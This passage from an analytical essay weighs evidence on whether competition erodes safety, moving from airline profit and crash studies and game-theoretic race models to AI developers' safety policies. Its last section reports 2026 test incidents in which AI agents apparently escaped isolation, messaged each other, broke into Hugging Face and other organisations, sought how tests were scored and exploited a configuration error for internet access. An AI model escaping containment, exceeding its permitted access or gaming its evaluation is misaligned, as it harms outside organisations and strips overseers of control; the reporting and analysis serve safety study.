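Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, which would produce this pattern even if profit had no effect on safety. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with its own long-run average. The link between profit and safety became stronger, so differences in the general quality of management cannot easily explain it. The table shows what these comparisons imply for airlines of different sizes. Incidents are hazardous events that do not cause death, serious injury or substantial damage.

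| Size of airline | Change in accidents if margin rises 5 points (1957–86) | Change in reported incidents (1981–86) |
|---|---|---|
| Small, under 75,000 departures a year | 13 percent fewer | 19 percent fewer |
| Medium | 9 percent fewer | 13 percent fewer |
| Large, over 225,000 departures a year | 3 percent fewer, possibly chance | 4 percent more |

The accident figures alone are too imprecise to prove that airline size matters. The incident figures differ clearly by size, but they are less trustworthy because a careful airline may report hazards that a careless one ignores. Rose thought a struggling airline might report fewer of its incidents, which would probably hide the effect of low profits at smaller airlines rather than exaggerate it.

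Rose suggested that large airlines may have less freedom to cut safety spending. The FAA may watch them more closely, and they fly so often that their accident records are a better measure of their safety. They can also borrow more easily or draw on reserves in a bad year. This could explain why Golbe found no link between profit and safety, since her sample contained only the major domestic airlines.

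Debt can improve or worsen an airline's safety. An airline can borrow to buy better equipment, but a heavily indebted one may take more risks with its creditors' money, which economists call moral hazard. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, found evidence of both effects. The benefits of investment outweighed moral hazard at financially healthy airlines, while the reverse was true at airlines in financial difficulty. A study that combined the two groups could miss both effects.

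Madsen's 2013 study is harder to reconcile with Rose's. He examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. According to BYU, his university, an accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that profits were above or below the target. He doubted that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target, but a small saving is most tempting when it might determine whether the airline reaches it.

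Rose's model could not have detected this pattern, because it allowed profit to affect risk in only one direction. Rose and Madsen also defined success differently. Madsen judged an airline against its own recent performance, so one that lost money every year could still be close to its goal. Even so, his finding that airlines are safer when they do much worse than usual is hard to reconcile with evidence that financial distress is dangerous.

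International evidence is closer to Rose's view. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, a study of 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016, reports fewer accidents at profitable airlines and at those with qualified directors and stable leadership. The larger sample strengthens the evidence, but countries with profitable, well-run airlines may also have stricter regulators and better airports, and it is hard to control for those differences fully.

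### How much of this is competition?

Many things besides competition can reduce an airline's profit. Stamolampros, in *Economic pressures on airlines’ safety performance*, found that accidents and incidents at US airlines were associated with general economic conditions, including the price of fuel. A study of profits is therefore evidence about competition only if competition lowered those profits.

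If a new rival cut an airline's margin by 5 percentage points, the airline's accident rate would rise by about 5 percent on Rose's average estimate. Accident rates were falling by about 7 percent a year, so this rise would undo roughly eight months of normal progress, or about two years for a small airline.

An effect of this size would cause deaths across a whole industry but would barely show in the national accident rate. Profit could therefore affect safety without interrupting the trend in that rate after 1978. The estimate is also an average across airlines and years, and a few managers might react much more recklessly than average.

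### Fewer engine overhauls

A firm can spend less on safety without becoming less safe if some of the money was achieving little. Kennet (1993) tested this in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* with engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. Rose describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 42 engines at seven airlines.

After deregulation, airlines ran their engines for significantly longer between major overhauls, but the engines did not shut down in flight more often as a result. Critics had feared that airlines would cut corners, but Kennet concluded that they had responded to competition by timing overhauls better, and perhaps by doing the work better.

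A second study, *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (Kennet, 1994), modelled an airline that weighs the cost of overhauling an engine against the cost of continuing to run it and risking a failure. The model fitted the engine histories after deregulation but not before it. Regulated airlines had apparently not been minimising these costs, perhaps because the government protected them from competitors with cheaper maintenance.

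This is a good reason not to assume that every saving reduces the safety margin. But engine failures are fairly visible. They happen often enough for airlines to learn from them, and an airliner can normally land safely after one, so an airline that waits too long between overhauls should find out before anyone dies. Boeing could not learn this way from the hours of testing it cut on the 737 MAX, because a design fault may stay hidden until a particular combination of failures occurs.

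### How investors react to a crash

If a crash costs a company enough, the company has a selfish reason to be careful even without a regulator. Economists measure that cost with an event study, which compares the company's share price after a crash with what it would probably have been without one.

Suppose a manufacturer is worth $500 million and its shares usually move in line with the market. In the five trading days after a crash, its shares fall by 5 percent and the market falls by 1 percent. The abnormal return, the part that the market does not explain, is

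−5 − (−1) = −4 percent,

and the crash appears to have cost shareholders 4 percent of $500 million, or $20 million.

One crash proves very little, however. If the shares typically move by 2 percent a day for reasons unrelated to the market, they will move by about 2 × √5 ≈ 4.5 percent over five days, so a 4 percent fall could easily be chance. Averaging 19 similar crashes reduces the noise to about 4.5 ÷ √19 ≈ 1 percent. An average fall of 4 percent is then convincing, provided that a few extreme cases do not dominate the average.

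*Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) examined 19 crashes in which the manufacturer seemed to be at fault, chosen from 76 crashes between 1966 and 1981, according to the Cato Institute's *Flight Equity*. The manufacturer's shares fell by 3.8 percent on average, a loss of about $21 million per crash. Chalk argued that regulation and lawsuits could not account for the whole loss, and that the market itself was punishing unsafe manufacturers.

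Rose was not convinced by Chalk's result, because one accident may have accounted for it. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10 percent of its market value, or $100 million, in four days, and another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. The company regained some of the loss once investigators began to suspect bad maintenance instead of the design. Chalk's data showed no statistically significant fall for Boeing or Lockheed after crashes of their aircraft.

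Even the 1979 figure depends on the method. Chalk put the lasting loss at 14 to 22 percent, depending on the end date. Another economist, Karels, tried to reproduce this and got results ranging from a 21 percent loss to a 1 percent gain, none of them distinguishable from chance.

The Sioux City crash of July 1989 shows how an event study can wrongly attribute a fall in share price to a crash. McDonnell Douglas shares fell by nearly 7 percent on the day of the crash, but the company had announced an unexpectedly large quarterly loss that day, and the aircraft crashed after the market had closed. On the next trading day, the shares fell by 0.9 percent and the market by 0.7 percent, an abnormal fall of only 0.2 percent, although early reports had already blamed the DC-10's hydraulic design.

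A loss of $21 million may be too small to change a manufacturer's decisions. Suppose strengthening the DC-10's cabin floors would have cost McDonnell Douglas roughly the $14 million that Chuck Miller had heard. Before the Paris crash, a manager who cared only about the share price would have done the work only if he or she thought it had at least a two-in-three chance of preventing such a crash. An optimistic manager could easily have put the chance lower.

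Regulators can impose much larger losses. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing an estimated $18.6 billion, more than a hundred times Chalk's average even after adjusting generously for inflation. The two amounts measure different things, but the gap supports Rose's suspicion that investors in 1979 were reacting more to the FAA than to the damage to the manufacturer's reputation. If so, market punishment is a poor substitute for a regulator willing to ground aircraft.

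### Airlines at fault

Airlines also lose value after a crash. Mitchell and Maloney studied 56 accidents between 1964 and 1987 in what Rose considers one of the more careful analyses. In the 34 cases where the pilots were to blame, the airline's shares fell by about 2.3 percent over two days, or $31 million in 1990 prices. Higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of the loss.

In the other 22 cases, where the airline was not at fault, the fall was about half as large and could have been chance. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines that are at fault. But the figures were so imprecise that investors might have treated both groups alike. Scheraga and Ornstein's *Market forces and airline safety* argued that airline shares move sharply after accidents because investors use them for short-term trading, which gives airlines no direct reason to become safer.

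Competition may increase the traffic an airline loses after a crash. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that crashes between 1960 and 1977 had almost no effect on demand for an airline's flights. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the airlines appeared to lose traffic equal to 10 to 15 percent of one month's business over the following four months. With more airlines and fares to choose from, passengers may have found it easier to avoid an airline that had just had a crash.

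The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from only thirteen crashes. The estimated loss of revenue averaged more than $100 million, far more than the fall in the airlines' market value. Rival airlines also gained few passengers, which would mean that most people who avoided an airline after a crash gave up their trips. Rose doubted that, and thought the question needed more data.

Event studies cannot show whether a small market reaction to a crash means that investors and passengers ignore safety. The reaction would be small if they did, but it could also be small if they cared about safety. They know that even a careful airline can have an accident, so one crash may not change their opinion of it much. They might still desert an airline that they knew to be careless, and fear of that could keep every airline careful.

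### How soon passengers return

Some passengers briefly avoided the DC-10 after the Sioux City crash. Barnett and two colleagues studied travel agency bookings on 14 routes and found that, in the first two weeks, about one in three people who would normally have chosen a DC-10 avoided it. After eight weeks, the DC-10's share of bookings was back within 10 percent of its earlier level, apparently without airlines cutting fares.

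The response to the 1979 DC-10 crash was similar. *After the Crash* (Barnett and LoFaso, 1983) compared market shares before and after the accident and found that travelers showed no detectable resistance to flying the DC-10 less than a year after it.

The 737 MAX is harder to study because regulators grounded it for twenty months, and it returned during a pandemic. Before its return, INFORMS (2020), the professional society for operations research, published an article that predicted any resistance to flying on the MAX would fade. If people avoided the plane, automated pricing would make its flights cheaper, and those who took one to save money would probably stop worrying after an uneventful trip.

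Divakaruni and Navarro (2025), in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, used the grounding of the MAX to study what happens when airlines lose an efficient aircraft. They compared US airlines that depended heavily on the MAX with those that did not, and found that the effects on fares and costs differed between airlines. The study did not measure passengers' reactions, so it does not show whether they were afraid of the aircraft.

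Passengers influence a manufacturer only indirectly, because its customers are airlines. Airlines know far more about aircraft than passengers do, and they suffer when a model fails. Karels found that when the FAA grounded the DC-10, American Airlines shares fell by 5.3 percent and those of other DC-10 operators by 2.9 percent, while airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. Airlines have good reason to demand safe designs, but they can do so only if the manufacturer tells them about the weaknesses, and the MAX's customers did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

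### From many airlines to two manufacturers

These studies work because there are many airlines, each makes thousands of flights, and their profits rise and fall at different times. None of this holds for the two makers of large airliners. Fatal design failures are also much rarer than airline accidents, most of which have causes such as crew error or poor maintenance.

Suppose manufacturers would produce one fatal design failure every ten years without close rivalry, and rivalry doubles the rate. Over twenty years we would expect four failures instead of two. But even if rivalry had no effect, there would be about a one in seven chance of four or more. A doubling of the risk could therefore go unnoticed for decades, and the absence of a clear statistical effect is only weak evidence that rivalry does not increase the risk.

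The delay between a decision and an accident is another obstacle. Rose could compare an airline's accidents with its profits the year before. But Boeing chose to re-engine the 737 in 2011, made MCAS more powerful in 2016 and had its first MAX crash in 2018, so it would be hard to know which year's competitive pressure to measure.

The airline studies suggest that financial pressure can probably affect safety even when the rules stay the same, which makes it plausible that competition influenced the MAX. They also suggest that the average effect is modest, so rivalry alone is unlikely to turn a careful manufacturer into a dangerous one.

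Safety hardly varied with profit among the large airlines in Rose's data, and Boeing and Airbus resemble those airlines in size and wealth. But if large airlines are safer partly because regulators and the public can see more of what they do, the comparison depends on how visible a manufacturer's decisions are. Much of the work on MCAS was hidden from the FAA, so Boeing may have had as much freedom to cut its safety margin as a small airline, with far more passengers at risk.

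## Models of two firms choosing how much safety to buy

There are too few airliner manufacturers to test statistically whether competition reduces safety, but a model can show which assumptions would lead a firm to reduce its safety margin because of a rival. We can then check whether those assumptions hold for airliners.

### A game with two makers

Suppose two makers are developing similar aircraft and will split a profit of 100 from all the available orders. Each decides whether to test fully or skip some tests, without knowing what the other will do. If both make the same choice, they finish together and get 50 each. If only one skips tests, it finishes first and gets 70, and its rival gets 30. A maker that skips tests has a 10 percent chance of an accident, which would cost it *L*.

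With *L* at 150, skipping has an expected cost of 15. The table shows what one maker can expect.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 50 | 30 |
| Skip tests | 70 − 15 = 55 | 50 − 15 = 35 |

Skipping is better by 5 in both columns, so each maker has reason to skip no matter what the rival does. Both therefore skip and end up with 35 each, although each would have had 50 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

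When *L* is 250, the expected cost rises to 25. A maker that skips testing then earns 45 against a careful rival and 25 against a careless one, instead of the 50 and 30 it would earn by testing, so both makers test.

Skipping always wins an extra 20 of the prize. A maker will therefore skip if

probability of an accident × *L* < 20.

At 10 percent, the dividing line is *L* = 200. A monopolist would get the whole 100 either way and have no reason to skip, so rivalry causes the carelessness in this game.

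In this model, liability changes firms' safety choices only when it crosses a threshold. Raising *L* from 50 to 150 makes careless firms poorer but no more careful, while raising it from 190 to 210 makes them careful. *L* includes only the losses that reach the firm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

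A firm also cannot lose more than it has. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes if their ability to pay caps their losses. A maker worth 150 that could cause 250 of damage will act as if *L* were 150 and skip the safety spending.

Even a large penalty may not deter a firm that underestimates its risk. If a firm believes the chance of an accident is 2 percent, it puts the expected cost at only 5 when *L* is 250, so it skips the tests. It would keep skipping them until *L* passed 1,000. The firm may be slow to learn its mistake from experience, because if it skips tests on ten projects, each with a true risk of 10 percent, it still has a 35 percent chance of never having an accident. Finding out the true risk would be a better remedy for overconfidence than raising damages,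 but the skipped tests may be the ones that would have revealed it.

### When an accident also hurts the rival

An accident can also harm the other maker, for example by frightening passengers or bringing stricter rules for everyone. Suppose *L* is 150 and each accident also costs the rival 100, so that skipping tests gives the rival an expected loss of 10. If its rival skips, a maker now expects 25 from skipping too, down from 35, and 20 from testing, down from 30, so skipping is still better by 5.

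The extra penalty doesn't change either firm's choice, because a firm suffers from its rival's accidents whether or not it tests. But it gives both firms a stronger reason to want a rule that binds them both, since agreeing to test is now worth 25 to each, up from 15. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar result for a race to build human-level AI, in which the players are not deterred however large the shared catastrophe is.

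The result is different if an accident wipes out the prize for both firms. Suppose there is no other penalty, and each firm that skips testing has a chance *q* of causing such an accident. A firm that skips alone expects 70 × (1 − *q*), which is more than the 50 it would get by testing if *q* is below about 29 percent. If both skip, each expects 50 × (1 − *q*)², which is more than it would expect as the only firm testing if *q* is below 40 percent.

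Between those two values, each firm does best by matching the other. At 35 percent, for example, each expects 50 if both test and 21 if both skip, and in either case neither would gain by switching alone. Both do better when both test, so a firm would skip mainly because it didn't trust the other to test.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem over time. Each of two firms advances a technology until it decides to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. While the danger is low relative to the profits, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does.

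If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race never goes beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. The firms still go at least as far as a monopolist would. If they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or are not confident enough that the rival is rational, they may race until a disaster occurs.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two causes of racing, which are competition for the prize and each firm's disregard for the danger it creates for others. In Gan's model, three AI companies race through a critical period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Removing competition for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of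 the gap between these outcomes, but its share falls to 65 percent when Gan averages over both orders in which the causes can be removed. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because Gan chose the companies' sensitivity to the prize so that they would race at an assumed speed.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

The model that later work on AI races most often builds on is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but say it can apply to other races with a large advantage for whoever finishes first. It has five variables:

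- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than taking risks.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- *c* − *s* is the team's score, and the team with the highest score wins.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, from 0 for indifference to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

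The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and would now win with a more dangerous AI, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

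*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*).

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill matters more.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to worry only about the team in second place. Suppose the leader has a capability advantage of *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*. The second team would have to lower its own safety to *s* − *Δ* to overtake, or it could lose and expect a payoff of *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*. A leader with a narrow advantage therefore takes almost no precautions.

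The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams makes every case in the table more dangerous, but it can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with many teams. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

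The finding about information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, knowing that a rival is close behind encourages a firm to take risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, prompt information makes it easier to stop, because a firm that knows its rival has stopped can stop too. The two results are compatible because they concern different facts about the rival. Aircraft makers seem badly placed on both counts, since they can follow each other's launches, orders and deliveries in the news but can't easily see how carefully a rival is testing.

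### What spreads when firms copy success

Managers may not calculate like the teams in these models. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. Pairs of players from a large population race through a series of rounds. A safe player pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *v*, but may suffer a setback that wipes out all its gains. Each round brings a small profit, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

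Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Inspectors may catch an unsafe player, which then earns nothing for that round.

When the prize is close and much larger than the profit from each round, two conditions decide the outcome. Let *p* be the chance that a player who is always unsafe suffers a setback. Two unsafe players share the prize *v* times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its gains only with probability 1 − *p*. They are therefore better off both being safe if

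*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than this to spread. Against an equal mix of opponents, a safe player wins half the prize from another safe player and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe player wins all of it from a safe player and half from another unsafe one, and does so *v* times as fast. Copying therefore favours safety only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, players copy each other into unsafe behaviour even though they would all do better if everyone were safe. This range widens as more teams join the race.

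When the prize is far off, the profits from each round matter more and safe behaviour usually spreads by itself, and the model can even produce too much caution. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes later work which found that punishing every unsafe player could also hold back useful innovation in some short races.

These warnings about excessive safety depend on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the racers' average payoff, and their model does not include passengers. Two firms that stand to gain might accept a 30 percent risk of a setback, but no airline passenger would.

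*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 338 people played a similar game online in pairs. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more right away, but increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

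The main predictions, registered in advance, failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Many still played unsafely at 90 percent, even though two players who always did so could expect about 7 points each over a typical nine rounds, compared with 59 each for two who always played safely.

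Fernández Domingos and Han reexamined the data and found that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less robust. This fits Boeing's position in 2011, but it is weak evidence that rivalry was to blame. Every player had a rival, so the experiment could not show how people behave without one. The players were also not engineers with careers and a regulator to think about.

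### Five conditions for cooperation

If careless competition leaves both firms worse off, they have a reason to cooperate on safety while still competing for sales. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make such cooperation easier. Each corresponds to a feature of the first game when *L* is 150.

| Condition | Meaning in the game |
|---|---|
| High trust | A maker thinks its rival will probably test |
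| Shared upside | Both testing brings each maker more than 50 |
| Low exposure | Testing alone brings more than 30 |
| Low advantage | Skipping alone brings less than 55 |
| Shared downside | Both skipping brings each maker less than 35 |

Trust alone doesn't help in that game, because a maker does better by skipping tests even if it is certain its rival will test. Trust matters much more when a disaster would destroy the whole prize. In that case, at a 35 percent risk of disaster, a firm does better by testing if it thinks there is at least a 27 percent chance its rival will test.

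The conditions also explain why the penalty on the rival had no effect. It made mutual skipping worse, which encourages cooperation, but it made testing alone worse by the same amount, which discourages it.

Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and punish cheating, which makes cooperation more likely than if they dealt only once. Askell and colleagues cite the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, as an example of fairly successful self-regulation. A similar programme in the chemical industry has a poorer reputation, possibly because a government regulator can back up the nuclear institute with sanctions. Aircraft makers would find it harder to punish each other, since they launch new models years apart and a cut in testing may stay hidden until an accident.

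### Which assumptions fail for airliners

The race models mostly assume a large prize for whoever comes first. Coming first matters somewhat less to airliner makers. The 737 MAX entered service more than a year after the A320neo and still won thousands of orders, and an airline unhappy with one maker may have to wait years for aircraft from the other. If skipping tests shifted only 5 of the prize instead of 20, an *L* of just over 50 would deter it. But the stakes are higher in a contest for a customer like American Airlines, and the market for the DC-10 and the TriStar was so small that it came close to having a single winner.

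A second assumption is that firms give up safety to gain speed. This describes the MAX poorly, since Airbus finished the A320neo in less time without a comparable disaster. Boeing's clearest trade was between safety and its customers' training costs. The first game can allow for this if the extra 20 comes from a cheaper product instead of an earlier one. Slowing the race would help in the other models, but it would not have removed Boeing's reason to keep training short.

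The models also usually assume that everyone knows the risk. But Boeing underestimated the danger of a false activation of MCAS, the FAA probably underestimated the danger after the Lion Air crash, and de Havilland trusted a misleading fatigue test on the Comet. The version of the first game with the mistaken 2 percent belief is closest to these cases, because it allows a firm to be reckless in effect without choosing to be.

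*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster also harms every team equally. The MAX crashes hurt mainly Boeing, while Airbus moved far ahead in deliveries. A manufacturer therefore has more reason to avoid a crash than a team in that model has to avoid a disaster.

Neither the first game nor Armstrong and colleagues' model includes a regulator. Suppose an inspector catches half of all skipped tests. With *L* at 150, a fine of just over 10 makes both firms test. With *L* at 250, a fine of just over 30 deters even the firm that thinks an accident has only a 2 percent chance. A fine for skipping tests can work where liability for accidents fails, because a firm that doubts it will have an accident can still expect the inspector to catch it.

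Economists disagree about how well weak regulation works. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reports that it backfired in an earlier model of AI suppliers, but not once the model included competition and bargaining in more detail.

Askell and colleagues suggest that established industries mostly avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. This explains well why airliners are so safe despite decades of rivalry. But certification protects only the parts of the safety margin that the regulator can see, and when Boeing expanded MCAS, its incentives were almost those of a firm in a model with no regulator.

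### When safety wins orders

Rivalry can also make firms more careful. Suppose that full testing costs each maker 10 but no longer causes delay, and that an accident would cost so little that skipping the tests has an expected cost of only 5. A monopolist would skip them, since it would expect to keep 95 of the prize of 100 instead of 90. Now suppose there are two makers, and buyers can see who tests and prefer tested aircraft. A firm that tests alone gets 60 of the prize, and its rival gets 40.

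| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 50 − 10 = 40 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Skip tests | 40 − 5 = 35 | 50 − 5 = 45 |

Unlike in the first game, cutting corners loses customers, so each maker tests whatever the other does. Each ends up with 40, although each would have had 45 if both had skipped testing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but this one benefits passengers.

This happens only if buyers care about safety and can judge it before an accident. Airlines care, but the MAX's customers could not judge a weakness that Boeing had not explained to them. Askell and colleagues use aviation software as an example of a product that customers cannot directly evaluate for safety.

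Certification may weaken the incentive further, because it shows airlines that both aircraft passed but not by how much. A maker that goes well beyond the standard may therefore get little credit for it. Even an obvious safety advantage may not be decisive. Airlines could easily see that the TriStar had more hydraulic systems than the DC-10, but the DC-10 sold better.

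## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

Investigators had to work out from emails and minutes how Airbus had affected Boeing's decisions. AI companies have published some of the equivalent evidence themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable AI models, both describe in their safety policies what they might do if a competitor is less careful.

An AI company's safety margin includes the tests it runs before releasing a model, the limits on what users can get the model to do, and the isolation and monitoring that keep the model under control during training and testing. Showing that competitive pressure led to harm requires the same four links as in aviation, starting with a rival's move and ending with harm that a larger margin would have prevented.

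Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies. Congressional staff could check Boeing's account against 600,000 pages of records, but readers of an AI company's policy usually have nothing to check it against. Companies also have more reason to announce a pause than a skipped test.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. A model that makes existing ways of causing severe harm easier must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model that creates new ways must also have them during development.

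OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said that it would first have to do four things:

1. Confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed.
2. Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. Assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
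4. Keep its own safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's.

The clause makes most sense for deliberate misuse. If people can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help them. The clause makes much less sense for accidents, because a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whatever other companies have released. Similarly, a weak cargo door on the TriStar would not have made the DC-10's any safer.

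The last condition limits how far standards could fall. Two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower their standards, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had risen. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

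OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so each use should leave a public record. The clause alone shows only that the company thought a rival's release might change its decisions. OpenAI later described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, went further than OpenAI's framework in one respect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what other developers did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

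The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 does depend on that. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

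| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
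| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of this commits Anthropic to delay when a rival with weak safety measures is close behind. Nor does it commit Anthropic to delay when it cannot tell how careful the rival is, because both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, too, the leader takes few precautions when its lead is small. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, dated 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

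Competition was one of several reasons for the revision. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) also said that its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. It added that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. That last problem would have existed even without competition. Anthropic's example was the highest standard for protecting a model from theft set out by RAND, a research organisation, which is "currently not possible" to meet and would probably need help from the national security community.

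But competition seems to have mattered a great deal. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy describes a situation in which one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, and says this had not yet happened. Anthropic therefore changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before any had done it, whereas Boeing acted only after American Airlines had ordered from Airbus.

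It is harder to show that the revision weakened any safeguard already in place. Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors did. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But dropping the old promise removed a limit on what the company could do later.

A rival's move can also raise standards. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own in 2023. The dates are public, but Anthropic is inferring that its example was the reason.

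### Reports of shorter testing

The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its clause about rivals shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. The shorter reviews look like a thinner safety margin, and competition is an obvious explanation.

OpenAI gave a different explanation. It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and was building automated tests to keep up, alongside slower examinations by experts. A two-week automated review might include more tests than a two-month manual one, but it might also miss problems that nobody had thought to write automated tests for. Competition could still be the reason OpenAI wanted to release models so often.

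*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition among a few laboratories makes people treat safety work as an obstacle, so that anyone who wants to delay a release has to prove the danger. As evidence that warnings may not reach decision-makers, it cites safety researchers who left their companies and said that products had come first. These researchers know far more than outsiders, but those who were satisfied with their company's caution had less reason to resign publicly, so we can't tell from the departures how common the problem is.

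Some pressure also comes from investors. Mills reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed steadily better models to justify their valuations. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. A company without rivals would still have to earn back its share of that money, although it could probably take longer to do so.

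### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

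METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That explains what they were doing inside Hugging Face's systems, but not why OpenAI's precautions failed to keep them out.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The tests were misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says the access was brief.

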